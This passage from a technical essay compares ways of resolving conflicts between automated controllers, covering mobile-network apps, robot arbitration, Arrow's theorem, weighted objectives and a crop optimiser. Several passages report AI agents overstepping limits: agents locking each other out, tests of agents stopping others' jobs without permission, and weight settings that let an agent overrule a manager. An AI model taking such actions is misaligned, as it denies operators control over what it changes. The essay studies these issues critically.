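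Live data from a well-controlled system are especially misleading. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that holds a variable steady against random disturbances, much as a thermostat does with room temperature. The controller's output directly affected the variable, yet the correlation between them was 0.002. The output's correlation with the disturbance, which the controller never sensed directly, was −0.999. Similarly, in a heated room, the heater's output closely follows the weather outside while the temperature hardly changes. A program that looked for correlations would infer that the heater has no effect on the room.

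Deliberately changing one setting gives better evidence, but other controllers can still hide the effect. In the two rooms joined by a doorway, when heater 1 gives off extra heat, controller 2 turns its own heater down and room 2 stays at its target. An engineer who watches only the temperatures will see no link, because the change appears in heater 2's setting. A test should therefore log every system's settings as well as its indicators, or switch the other controllers off.

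### Tolerate, defer or mitigate

Once a detector reports a conflict, the operator must decide whether to intervene. Blocking a command takes time and may stop a useful action, and some conflicts end by themselves. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* estimates the benefits and drawbacks of intervening in each case. It tolerates conflicts when intervening is not worthwhile, mitigates them when it clearly is, and defers the rest to reassess later.

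In simulations with four applications, this selective rule gained 0.132 units of net benefit per intervention, 3.9 times as much as intervening every time. But averaged over all detected conflicts, it gained only 0.027, compared with 0.034 for always intervening. A simpler rule, which intervened whenever the expected net benefit was positive, did best at 0.047. The selective rule makes sense mainly for an operator who can make only a few interventions, or who thinks the model underestimates the downsides of intervening. All these benefits were calculated with the model's own formula, not from measured network performance.

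*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* bases the decision on how far off a prediction might be. In its example, a coverage application requests 1 decibel more transmit power and an energy application requests 1 decibel less. The operator wants the weakest signal in the cell to be at least −95 dBm (on this scale, −90 is stronger than −95). The two requests cancel out, so the predicted signal is the same as the current one.

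To find the margin of error, the method compares earlier predictions with what happened. For 95% coverage it sorts 180 past errors by size and takes the 172nd, because 181 × 0.95 rounds up to 172. That error is 3.36 decibels, which gives three zones:

| Present signal | Reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −91.64 dBm or stronger | Acceptable even if the prediction is 3.36 too high | Tolerate: both requests go through |
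| −98.36 to −91.64 dBm | Could fall on either side of −95 | Defer: hold back the power cut and measure again |
| Weaker than −98.36 dBm | Unacceptable even if the prediction is 3.36 too low | Mitigate: reduce or block the power cut |

After deferring twice, for half a second each time, the method mitigates the conflict by allowing as much of the power cut as the margin permits. If the prediction is −92.5 dBm, the coverage application's extra decibel raises it to −91.5 dBm, and subtracting 3.36 dB leaves −94.86 dBm. This is 0.14 dB above the limit, so the energy application may cut power by 0.14 dB.

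The main result, a 30% reduction in unnecessary interventions, comes from one selected simulation run with 400 conflicts. A fixed-priority rule overrode the energy application all 400 times, while triage mitigated 280 conflicts, deferred 101 and tolerated 19. Because deferral also holds back the energy application's command, triage failed to carry out the applications' commands as issued in 381 cases, only 4.75% fewer than the priority rule. The comparison also did not establish that the 120 mitigations triage avoided would have been unnecessary.

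The effect on the network is better evidence. Over 20 runs the average results were:

| Policy | Throughput (Mbps) | Radio energy (joules) | Signal below −95 dBm at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

Triage did best on every measure, but the reason is unclear. In any given state, it lets through at least as much of the energy application's power cut as the priority rule does, so one would expect the signal to be weaker, not stronger. Until someone explains the improvement, other operators should be cautious about expecting it on their own networks.

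### When the sandbox or the past is a poor guide

Profiles and predictions are useful only if the sandbox resembles the live network. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) notes that methods used before deployment depend on how accurately their offline profiles and learned graphs represent the network. A sandbox that is accurate at first can also become outdated as traffic and interference change.

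Almohammedi and colleagues check for drift continuously. Their controller uses a digital twin, a running simulation of the network, to choose a compromise between a coverage application and an energy application. After each decision, it compares the predicted result with the real one and updates a running average of the errors, with recent ones weighted more. If the average passes a limit, the controller ignores the twin and returns to the best setting that has already worked.

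When the twin was shifted by 10 decibels, checking its errors reduced regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, from 11.19 to 0.55. The check needs a warm-up period, and the fallback works only while the best setting stays roughly the same. The check also detects a bad prediction only after it has affected the live network. That delay is acceptable for a brief drop in signal but not for a fertiliser dose.

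The triage method's margin of 3.36 decibels depends on a related assumption, known as exchangeability, that future errors come from the same process as past ones. In separate runs without mitigation, the margin covered 94.7% of errors, close to the intended 95%. Once triage starts to block commands, however, it changes the transmit power and therefore the conditions in which later errors occur.

Other work on conformal prediction, the same statistical technique, treats this as a general problem. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) notes that a controller in use produces different states from those in its calibration data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds the same problem when several agents update their safety margins, because new margins change the agents' behaviour and therefore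 the errors. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) proves that a predictor can keep its coverage if repeated retraining brings it close to a stable point, where its use no longer changes the data much. The remaining loss of coverage grows with the distance from that point and with how sensitive the data are to the predictor. An operator could apply this by recalibrating on errors collected while triage is running.

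The triage method's safety guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. It limits wrongly tolerated conflicts to 5% of all conflicts, but triage tolerated only 4.8% of them, so it would have met that limit even if all of those decisions had been wrong. More reassuringly, the signal never fell below −95 dBm after a tolerated conflict. But the simulation left out some of the variation that makes real signals hard to predict. Reclassifying the same reports with a margin of 10 decibels reduced the share that triage could settle without deferring from 88.5% to 49.5%.

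### Agents whose actions nobody can list

These methods need a list of parameters, which a language-model agent does not come with. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) examined 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 let the model choose each next step in a loop. Such an agent may replace its plan halfway through a task, and afterwards nobody can reliably work out which plan led to which action.

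An operator can still list what the agent has permission to change. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting one backend, a graph of permissions would have shown all three connected to the same machine before they started. Permissions usually cover far more than an agent will use, so this graph will show many conflicts that never happen. *ClashBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents whose task collides with one already running, distinguishes sharing a resource from conflicting over it. If a server has 64 gigabytes of memory and a running job uses 40, a new job that needs 20 can share it, but one that needs 30 cannot. The tests measure whether an agent whose job doesn't fit alters or stops the running job without permission.

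Sandbox profiles carry over less well. Anthropic's agents locked one another out only after their work began to disappear, so a profile of one agent working alone would not have shown any lockouts. Triage also carries over less well, because it requires a numerical indicator, a record of comparable past errors and a conflict that can safely wait half a second. An agent can delete a file in less than half a second.

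*OpenKedge* (2026) proposes checking each change just before it happens. Agents submit proposed actions, and the software converts each one into statements about the state the system would be in afterwards. Two proposals conflict if their statements cannot both be true of the same resource. The check would catch an order to rewrite a backend in Go and another to rewrite it in Rust, even if nobody had listed the agents' possible actions. But it approves proposals that concern separate resources, so if the irrigation and fertiliser tools were agents, it would let one water the field just after the other had fertilised it, even with heavy rain on the way.

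## Rules for deciding whose action takes effect

Once an operator decides that a conflict needs a response, something has to determine which command reaches the machine. *Arbitration* is the rule or component that does this. Most designs use one of these simple rules or combine several:

| Rule | What it needs | What takes effect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last request wins | Nothing | The newest command | The setting swings back and forth |
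| Fixed priority | A ranking of the systems | The highest-ranked system's command | A low-ranked system may never meet its goal |
| Lock or time slot | A record of who holds the setting, and until when | The holder's command | Urgent changes wait, and the next holder undoes the last one's work |
| Averaging | A number from each system | The mean, which may be weighted | The compromise can be worse than either command |
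| Voting | A score from each system for every option | The option with the highest total | A system that uses bigger numbers dominates |
| Hard-limit filter | A list of limits and a way to predict breaches | Any command that breaks no limit | It cannot choose between two permitted commands |

When nobody installs a rule, the most recent request takes effect by default. This let the throughput and energy applications overwrite each other on the test network, and it favours whichever system sends commands most often.

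Fixed priority stops the swings only if the arbitrator stores the winning command. Suppose a high-ranked system sets a factory line's speed at noon, and a low-ranked one requests a different speed a minute later. If the arbitrator compares only requests that arrive together, the second request takes effect. The rule must therefore protect each command for a period. Even then, it can be needlessly strict. Zolghadr and colleagues found that priority suppressed harmless requests between applications with compatible goals.

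When a system requests a lock on a setting, the arbitrator refuses requests from other systems until the holder releases the lock or it expires. Time slots also give one system at a time exclusive control, but on a timetable. Systems that need several locks can block each other indefinitely. If an irrigation tool holds the pump and waits for the fertiliser valve, while a fertiliser tool holds the valve and waits for the pump, neither can start. Requiring every tool to request the pump before the valve prevents this. Locks can also slow the switching between conflicting settings without ending it. If a heater and an air conditioner with different targets take hourly turns, the room still alternates between warm and cool.

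A filter enforces limits without ranking the goals. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) separates limits imposed by law and safety from trade-offs that people may reasonably settle in different ways. For a drone that monitors the environment, a filter can enforce airspace rules but cannot decide how to balance data quality against disturbance to wildlife. The filter also has to check commands together. If a factory may draw at most 100 kilowatts, two machines that request 60 each would pass separate checks but exceed the limit when both run.

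An arbitrator can also accept neither command. According to Wadud and colleagues, an O-RAN Alliance report on configuration changes lists alternatives to accepting one request: rejecting all requests, deferring, and sending a notification. Rejecting all requests leaves the old setting in place, which may not suit any of the systems.

### Averaging two safe routes into a collision

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide is heading straight for the middle of a crate 2 metres wide and 4 metres away. One navigation module looks for the shortest route and commands a 20-degree left turn. Another looks for smooth ground and commands a 20-degree right turn. Either turn would move the robot about 1.46 metres sideways by the time it draws level with the crate. It needs 1.3 metres to get past, so both routes are safe. Averaging the two commands sends the robot straight ahead into the crate.

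Giving the modules different weights barely helps. If the first module has three quarters of the weight, the robot turns 10 degrees to the left and still hits the crate. It must turn at least 18 degrees to miss the crate, so one module must have about 95% of the weight, which is close to giving that module fixed priority.

Averaging two commands works when results change smoothly between them and the settings in between are acceptable, but it fails when a bad option lies between two good ones.

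### Layered control and voting in robots

Robotics researchers developed two influential ways to decide whose action takes effect. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks built a robot's controller in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from touching things, the next made it wander, and a third made it explore by heading for distant places. Engineers built and tested each layer before adding the next. A higher layer could read a lower layer's data and replace some of its signals for a set time. When the higher layer stopped sending, the lower layer's signals took effect again.

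Brooks's robot had no central arbitrator because the priorities were built into the connections between layers. The wandering layer, which was above the collision layer, combined its chosen heading with the collision layer's measure of how strongly nearby obstacles should repel the robot, then replaced the collision layer's steering command. The designer of the wandering layer therefore had to know how the collision layer worked. A vendor adding a product to somebody else's system often doesn't know how the existing parts work.

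Julio Rosenblatt used voting in *DAMN: A Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* (1997). Each module scores every candidate turn from −1 to +1 instead of sending a single command. A central arbitrator multiplies the scores by each module's weight, adds them up and picks the highest total. For the robot and the crate, the votes might be:

| Turn | Shortest-route module | Smooth-ground module | Total |
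|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Straight ahead | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 20° right | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The robot turns left. Voting avoids the collision because the scores show that both modules reject the middle option, which their commands alone did not show. But every module has to evaluate every option, even those it would never choose.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) applies the same idea to learned controllers. Each module learns to estimate the long-term reward of each action by its own measure, and the arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum of estimates. This produces the best overall behaviour if the modules use a suitable learning method and the sum of their rewards reflects what the designer wants.

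That condition is hard to meet with modules from different suppliers. If the smooth-ground module's developer had used a scale from −10 to +10, its votes would be 4, −10 and 10. The totals would become 5 for left and 10.2 for right, and the robot would turn right because of the module's larger scale, even though its preferences had not changed.

### Why no arbitrator can meet every reasonable condition

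Simpkins and Isbell (2019) measured this effect in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated rabbit on a grid of 25 squares. One module looked for food and the other avoided a wolf. When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, an arbitrator that added the modules' scores settled at clearly lower performance.

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) had argued that the problem goes deeper than addition. As Simpkins and Isbell recount, they listed five properties that an arbitrator should have:

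- **Universality:** it works with any set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers one action, the arbitrator selects it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the choice between two actions does not depend on what other actions are available.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the scale of one module's scores does not change the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no module always gets its way.

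With three or more actions, no arbitrator can have all five. The proof relies on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining voters' preferences. Suppose each module's scale has an arbitrary unit and zero, like a temperature scale. When the arbitrator compares two actions, independence lets it use only the scores for those two. But rescaling can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order, so 3 and 1 can become 100 and 99. Scale invariance therefore means the arbitrator can use only each module's order of preference, as in Arrow's theorem.

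Arrow proved that no method of combining such orders into a consistent ranking meets the remaining conditions. Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three modules rank three actions as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | Left | Straight | Right |
| Module 2 | Straight | Right | Left |
| Module 3 | Right | Left | Straight |

Two of the three prefer left to straight, two prefer straight to right, and two prefer right to left, so whichever the arbitrator picks, a majority prefers another direction. Arrow's theorem shows that replacing majority voting with another method only changes which condition fails.

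The result is weaker if scores have a meaningful zero. If every score is positive, the arbitrator can multiply the scores instead of adding them. Increasing one module's scores tenfold then increases every product tenfold, so the order of the products stays the same. This works for quantities such as throughput, but not for the rabbit, whose rewards include negative numbers, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one.

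Designers therefore have to give up at least one property. A fixed priority order violates non-dictatorship, since the top-ranked system always wins. Adding up scores violates scale invariance, so somebody has to put the systems' scores on a common scale before combining them.

Simpkins and Isbell also give up non-dictatorship, but their dictator is the arbitrator. It has its own reward, separate from the modules' rewards. It receives 1 for finding food, 0.5 for surviving a step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. At each step it picks a module, and that module picks the action. It learns to pick the wolf module when the wolf is near and the food module otherwise. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten did not reduce the arbitrator's performance.

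The test somewhat favoured this design, because the researchers evaluated both arbitrators with the score they had used to train their own. The arbitrator also cannot choose an action that is second best for both modules, since it always hands the decision to one of them. Most importantly, somebody still has to decide how much a meal is worth compared with a step survived. Simpkins (2017) points out in an earlier thesis, *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, that if the designer sets no penalty for starvation, the obvious policy is to avoid the wolf and ignore the food.

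### QACM

Mobile-network researchers have proposed arbitrators that choose a setting by how well it meets each application's target. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *QACM*, describe a method whose name stands for quality-of-service-aware conflict mitigation. It needs a range of possible settings, a target and a weight for each application, and a model that predicts each indicator at each setting. For every setting in the range it follows these steps:

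1. Predict each application's indicator.
2. Convert the indicator to a z-score, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that megabits and watts share one scale.
3. Measure how far the result falls short of the target, counting zero if it meets the target.
4. Calculate the cost.

cost = 1,000 × (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) − m²

Here w is an application's weight, d is its shortfall and m is the number of targets met. QACM applies the setting with the lowest cost.

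QACM's stated aim is to maximise the number of applications that meet their targets, but the factor of 1,000 gives that number little influence. With three applications, m² is at most 9, and a weighted shortfall of only 0.009 standard deviations counts as much. In effect, QACM minimises the total weighted shortfall, which can be lowest when one application has all of it.

The z-scores also break the independence condition. The standard deviation depends on all the settings in the data, so including extreme settings that nobody would choose can change which of two ordinary settings wins.

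Wadud and colleagues tested QACM on invented applications that wanted different values of one parameter. Labelled A to D here, they gave these results:

| Applications | Weights | Setting chosen | Targets met | Target missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Equal | 23 | A, B | C |
| A, B, C | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 5 | A, C | B |
| A, B, C, D | Equal | 22 | A, B, D | C |
| A, B, C, D | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 22 | A, B, D | C |

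With three applications, the weights determined whether B or C lost. Once D joined, C lost under both sets of weights, even though its weight in the last row was higher than A's or B's.

In a more realistic simulation of two base stations and ten phones, an energy application requested a transmit power of 6 dBm and a coverage application requested 40 dBm. With equal weights, QACM set the power to 15 dBm, which met the energy target exactly but left throughput 3% below its target. With 90% of the weight on coverage, it set the power to 16 dBm, which met the throughput target but put power use 5% above its target.

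The main benchmark rule picks the setting with the highest product of the applications' scores. It chose 6 dBm, which left throughput 39% short. However, the paper defines those scores as z-scores, which are negative for below-average values. Throughput and power use are both low at 6 dBm, so two negative scores probably multiplied to give a high product. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that QACM would beat a rule that multiplies positive scores.

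The same team compared QACM with simpler rules in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024), using 500 simulated runs with four base stations and 100 phones. An energy application requested a power of 3 dBm (2 milliwatts), and a handover application then requested 50 dBm (100 watts). QACM delivered 90–100% more data per joule than giving priority to either application. Compared with letting the last request take effect, it had about 17% fewer lost connections and 2.2% fewer handovers.

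Resetting the power to its default of 30 dBm caused more lost connections than any other rule, although the default lies between the two requests. The experiment covered only one conflict, in which the requested power levels differed by a factor of 50,000, so each priority rule applied an extreme setting. Priority rules might work much better when two applications request similar values.

### Trying each action in a digital twin

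QACM is only as good as its predictions. Almohammedi and colleagues obtain predictions from a digital twin and allow for its errors. Their arbitrator considers 21 power levels between an energy application's request of 10 dBm and a coverage application's request of 46. For each level it calculates:

value = throughput − w × power

Throughput is in megabits per second, power is in watts, and w is the operator's weight for energy. The arbitrator applies the level with the highest predicted value, or the best level already tried if the twin has drifted.

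The best power level depends heavily on the weight w. It was about 29 dBm (0.8 watts) at a weight of 0.1, and equal to the energy application's request at a weight of 5. Throughput dipped at fairly high power because a stronger signal interferes with neighbouring cells, then partly recovered near the maximum. The researchers chose to switch completely between the twin's power level and the fallback, because blending the two could produce a level where throughput dips.

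They compared several rules over seven energy weights and six levels of error in the twin. In the table, a loss of 0 means the best available value and 1 means the worst:

| Rule | Average loss | Share of service targets met |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with error check | 0.017 | 74% |
| Energy application always wins | 0.046 | 100% |
| QACM-style selection | 0.046 | 100% |
| Fixed midpoint | 0.053 | 50% |
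| Twin without error check | 0.159 | 72% |
| Coverage application always wins | 0.665 | 50% |

The ranking of the rules depends on the measure. Checking the twin's errors gave the lowest loss, but the QACM-style rule met every service target. Always obeying the energy application also met every target, because the targets favoured low power, with a ceiling of 19 dBm and a throughput floor of 70% of the maximum. An operator with strict contracts might reasonably prefer either of these last two rules to the twin.

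The twin's advantage is probably somewhat overstated. The researchers tried five limits for the acceptable prediction error and reported results from the same runs they had used to pick the best one. The twin was also a copy of the simulated network with only the power of the neighbouring cells deliberately set wrong, whereas a real twin could be wrong in many ways at once.

### OpenKedge and agents' proposed changes

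Methods that score every possible setting suit a number such as transmit power. For language-model agents, *OpenKedge* arbitrates between proposed changes instead. When two proposals conflict, it gives each a priority:

priority = α × authority + β × trust

Authority reflects the role of the person or agent making the proposal, and trust is a score from 0 to 1 that changes with performance. The system's designer chooses α and β. OpenKedge also sets a maximum age for proposals, so that an agent cannot win with outdated information. If the priorities are equal, it refers the decision to someone else.

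The choice of α and β can determine whether an agent may overrule a person. In an invented example, a manager has an authority of 2 and a trust score of 0.6, while an agent has an authority of 1 and a trust score of 0.95. If α and β are both 1, the manager wins by 2.6 to 1.95. If α stays at 1 and β is 3, the agent wins by 3.85 to 3.8.

Written policies can override these scores. In one of OpenKedge's examples, a policy forbids an agent to change whether a business is listed as open or closed if the owner has changed that status within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. Once the hour has passed, the policy no longer stops the same agent from reversing the owner's decision.

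After approving a proposal, OpenKedge issues temporary credentials that allow only the approved action on the named resource. An agent given credentials to restart one server could not use them to delete another. This restriction matters because an arbitrator has little effect if the losing agent can make its change anyway.

In tests, OpenKedge rejected an agent's proposal to mark a business closed when a human operator had proposed marking it open. It also blocked an agent from deleting a cloud server that other services still needed. With 10,000 proposals, repeated runs gave identical results, and checking the policies took 11 milliseconds on average.

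These tests show that the software applies its rules consistently and quickly, but not that the rules are good, since a mistaken policy would also give identical results every time. The project's developers acknowledge that people have to foresee situations and write the policies for them by hand. The tests also did not compare OpenKedge with a simpler rule, such as always giving human operators priority.

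If three agents were rewriting one backend in different programming languages and had equal authority and trust, OpenKedge would probably handle the conflict correctly. It would detect a tie and pass the decision on before any agent had locked out another. But if one agent had a slightly higher trust score, OpenKedge would choose that agent's language regardless of what the company needed.

### Who sets the ranking

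All these methods depend on numbers that someone has to choose. In QACM, a supervising application sets the weights according to the network operator's policy and can change them as conditions change. For example, if many calls are dropping, it can give the handover application more weight. This leaves the decision with the operator, who is accountable to the customers.

In QACM, each application predicts its own indicator, so a vendor could still get a better setting by exaggerating how badly its application would perform at other settings. Wadud and colleagues suggest that a separate application could make the predictions, which would prevent this.

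Autili and colleagues object to fixing priorities at design time, because people affected by a system disagree and their preferences change. They propose that systems negotiate trade-offs while running, within fixed legal and safety limits. Their paper sets out a research agenda but does not test such a system. Their objection is strongest where a decision affects people who had no part in setting the priorities, such as residents under a drone's flight path.

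Even a well-chosen ranking can leave a goal permanently unmet. The factory line with the fixed fan has one system that wants 600 units an hour and another that wants a power draw of 54 kilowatts. Arbitration gives these results:

| Rule | Line speed | Units an hour | Kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output system has priority | 10 | 600 | 60 |
| Power system has priority | 8 | 480 | 54 |
| Averaging | 9 | 540 | 57 |
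| Hourly turns | 10, then 8 | 540 on average | 57 on average |

Priority and averaging both hold the speed steady, so an alarm triggered by swings in speed would never go off, even though one system misses its target every hour under priority and both do under averaging. Giving a system more weight the longer it misses its target would only divide the shortfall between the systems over time, as the hourly turns do.

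To find conflicts that no ranking can resolve, the factory can record how long each indicator stays outside its accepted range and how often the arbitrator refuses each system's requests. If the power system misses its target every hour for a month, a different ranking will only move the shortfall to the output system, so the factory has to make the fan adjustable or change one of the targets.

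## Giving the systems one shared objective

Arbitration leaves each system with its own goal and chooses between their commands. An organisation can instead decide how to trade off its goals and set those trade-offs in one objective for all its systems. It then needs either a single controller that pursues this objective or a way to train separate controllers to pursue it.

### Weights, limits and rankings

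In an invented example, a factory line running at speed s earns a profit of 20s − s² dollars a day and emits s tonnes of carbon dioxide. A production tool that maximises profit sets the speed to 10, at which the line earns $100 a day. An environmental tool that minimises emissions sets the speed to 0, which stops the line.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each goal by a weight and adds the results. If each tonne counts as a loss of $8, the objective becomes:

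20s − s² − 8s = 12s − s²

This is highest at a speed of 6, where the line earns $84 before the charge. Compared with the production tool's choice, the factory gives up $16 of profit and avoids 4 tonnes.

The factory could also maximise profit under a cap of 6 tonnes. Profit rises with speed up to 10, so the line runs as fast as the cap allows, which is again 6. The cap's *shadow price* is the rate at which profit falls as the cap tightens. At speed s, profit changes at a rate of 20 − 2s, so the shadow price at a speed of 6 is $8 per tonne. The charge equals this shadow price, so it leads to the same speed as the cap.

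The charge and the cap no longer give the same result when conditions change. If the product sells for more and profit becomes 24s − s², the $8 charge results in a speed of 8 and emissions of 8 tonnes. The cap still holds emissions at 6 tonnes, but its shadow price rises to $12. A charge therefore suits an organisation that knows what a tonne is worth to it, and a cap suits one that knows how much it may emit. *Position* (2025), a critique of fixed penalties in machine learning, explains that a penalty produces the desired limit only if its weight is close to the shadow price, which developers don't know in advance.

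*Strict ranking* means pursuing the first goal as far as possible and using the second only to break ties. On this line it works no better than fixed priority, because only one speed maximises profit, which leaves no ties to break. It becomes useful when the first goal only has to reach a set level. For example, if a profit of at least $96 is enough, any speed from 8 to 12 is acceptable, and 8 is the best of these for the environmental goal.

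| Objective | Speed | Profit | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit minus $8 per tonne | 6 | $84 | 6 tonnes |
| Most profit with at most 6 tonnes | 6 | $84 | 6 tonnes |
| Profit first, then emissions | 10 | $100 | 10 tonnes |
| Emissions first, then profit | 0 | $0 | 0 tonnes |
| Profit of at least $96, then emissions | 8 | $96 | 8 tonnes |

### Where weighted sums go wrong

A weight has to match the units of the quantity it multiplies. If new software records the line's emissions in kilograms and nobody changes the weight of 8, each tonne counts as a loss of $8,000 and the line stops. *Position* adds that a weight that works for one task may fail on another, that several weights have to be chosen together, and that each attempt at choosing them can take a full training run.

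Putting every goal on a scale from 0 to 1 still sets an exchange rate between them, but hides it. Suppose the line's top speed is 10, profit ranges from $0 to $100, and emissions range from 0 to 10 tonnes. With equal weights, a tonne of emissions counts as much as $10 of profit, and the best speed is 5. If the line could run at 20, profit would have the same range but emissions would go up to 20 tonnes. A tonne would then count as much as $5, and the best speed would be 7.5. Nobody would choose a speed above 10, yet including those speeds changes the best one, and QACM's z-scores have the same problem.

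Some good compromises are also out of reach for any weights. Consider a plant with only three modes:

| Mode | Profit | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | $100 | 10 tonnes |
| Half | $40 | 5 tonnes |
| Off | $0 | 0 tonnes |

Full, half and off are all on the Pareto front. With a charge of w dollars per tonne, full scores 100 − 10w, half scores 40 − 5w and off scores 0. Half beats full only if w is above 12 and beats off only if w is below 8, so no charge makes half the best option. A cap of 5 tonnes does, because it rules out full, and without a charge half scores 40 and off scores 0.

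The difficulty is that the front is non-convex, meaning it has a dent. The half mode lies below the straight line between the other two modes; at 5 tonnes, that line gives a profit of $50. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the general rule. Optimizing a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a point on the front, but every point is guaranteed to be reachable only if the front has no dent. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) tried a range of weights on a dented front and found that the weighted sum reached only the two end points, while several other formulas reached the middle.

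One alternative, the weighted Tchebycheff formula, measures how far each goal falls short of its best possible value and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. The half mode falls short by 60% of the full range on profit and 50% on emissions. Each of the other modes falls short by 100% on one goal, so equal weights select the half mode. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses this formula to improve the software that surrounds language-model agents. The formula's advantage mattered little in the paper's tests because the goals hardly conflicted, and on one benchmark a single version was best on both. Limits can also reach dented parts of a front, although *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) notes that they usually take more computation.

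A dent matters less if the plant can switch freely between modes. Running at full for half the day and shutting down for the rest would earn $50 and emit 5 tonnes, which is better than the half mode. The dent is still an obstacle for choices that cannot be averaged, such as the design of a building, and for services that suffer when a setting changes back and forth.

Developers also choose weights without considering their consequences. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined reward formulas from published research on self-driving cars and calculated how often a car could crash before the penalties outweighed the rewards for successful driving. Under one formula, the two balanced at a collision every 0.11 km, or about nine per kilometre. Its developers probably did not mean to accept that rate.

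Many such weights come from trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) combines penalties for nearby obstacles, wrong speeds, lane changes and acceleration, using weights of 1, 0.5, 20, 0.01 and 0.01 found this way. Adjusting the weights until the car drives well lets an engineer judge its behaviour directly, but the weights then reflect only the situations that the engineer tried.

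### A crop optimiser that subtracts damage from profit

Farming offers a recent example of a weighted sum with explicit prices. Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Agri-SCHOLAR*, describe a system that advises maize growers every week. Language-model agents propose sensible ranges for fertiliser and irrigation. A numerical optimiser then tries out plans within those ranges in a crop simulator called APSIM, and looks for the highest value of:

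revenue − production cost − priced environmental damage

The damage term charges $1.24 for each kilogram of nitrogen leached, $0.75 for each millimetre of water that drains below the roots and $7.47 for each kilogram of carbon lost from the soil. It also charges for waterlogging and nitrogen beyond what the crop needs. Grain is worth $1.04 per kilogram, so the charge for a kilogram of leached nitrogen equals the value of about 1.2 kg of grain.

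One optimiser sets both water and nitrogen, so it can account for fertiliser that irrigation would wash out. Watering wet soil costs money and also increases the damage term in the shared objective.

Charan and colleagues simulated 11 seasons in an irrigated and a rain-fed region of South Asia, and compared the system with each region's standard calendar for fertiliser and irrigation. The average results per hectare were:

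| | Irrigated region | Rain-fed region |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, standard calendar | 6,478 kg | 5,909 kg |
| Yield, optimiser | 7,461 kg | 7,235 kg |
| Profit after damage, standard calendar | $5,959 | $5,715 |
| Profit after damage, optimiser | $7,025 | $7,037 |
| Change in priced damage | −46% | −3% |

In the irrigated region, nitrate leaching fell by 53% under the optimiser, even though production cost $186 more per hectare. The 2023 season shows how both could happen. The optimiser irrigated once, during a dry spell, while the calendar schedule included six irrigations regardless of rain. The optimiser also applied 180 kg of nitrogen as urea alone, compared with 150 kg in total under the calendar. These figures contradict the paper's remark that the calendar used about 77% more nitrogen. In the rain-fed region, there was no irrigation to improve, and rain probably caused most of the drainage.

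The results are good evidence that optimising a joint objective can reveal waste that a fixed calendar leaves in place. They are weaker evidence of what a farm would gain, because the same simulator was used to choose the plans and to evaluate them. Unlike the calendar, the optimised plans were also tuned to the formula used to score them.

In a further test, Charan and colleagues replaced the language model's ranges with wide, fixed ones. Priced damage rose by 20%, but profit after damage still rose by 2.5%, because the extra $54 of damage per hectare came with about $228 in extra income and savings. The new plans scored better on the formula, but the researchers considered them worse. Some doses were too small to spread, and one put 190 kg of nitrogen on a newly planted crop that could not yet take it up. The formula evidently left out something the researchers cared about, which the language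 model's ranges had accounted for.

With no upper limits, the optimiser applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare in the first week of the 2019 season, which ended in a loss of $2,887. That much nitrogen costs about $3,900, so a smaller dose would almost certainly have scored better. The search probably missed the best plan even by its own formula.

### Modules that plan as if they were in charge

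Charan and colleagues use one optimiser to make every decision. Separate learners can also serve a common goal. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a scheme in which each module reports a value for each action, and an arbitrator adds the values and picks the action with the highest total. Whether this works depends on what each module assumes about the next step.

Imagine a repair robot with enough battery to fix one of two machines. Module 1 gets 10 points if the robot fixes machine 1, and module 2 gets 10 if it fixes machine 2. The robot can also wait for a turn. Rewards lose 10% of their value for each turn of delay, so a module that expects to choose the next action values waiting at 9:

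| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix machine 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fix machine 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The robot waits. The values are the same on the next turn, so it waits again and never fixes anything. Each module calculates its values as if its own machine will be fixed next, but the robot can fix only one.

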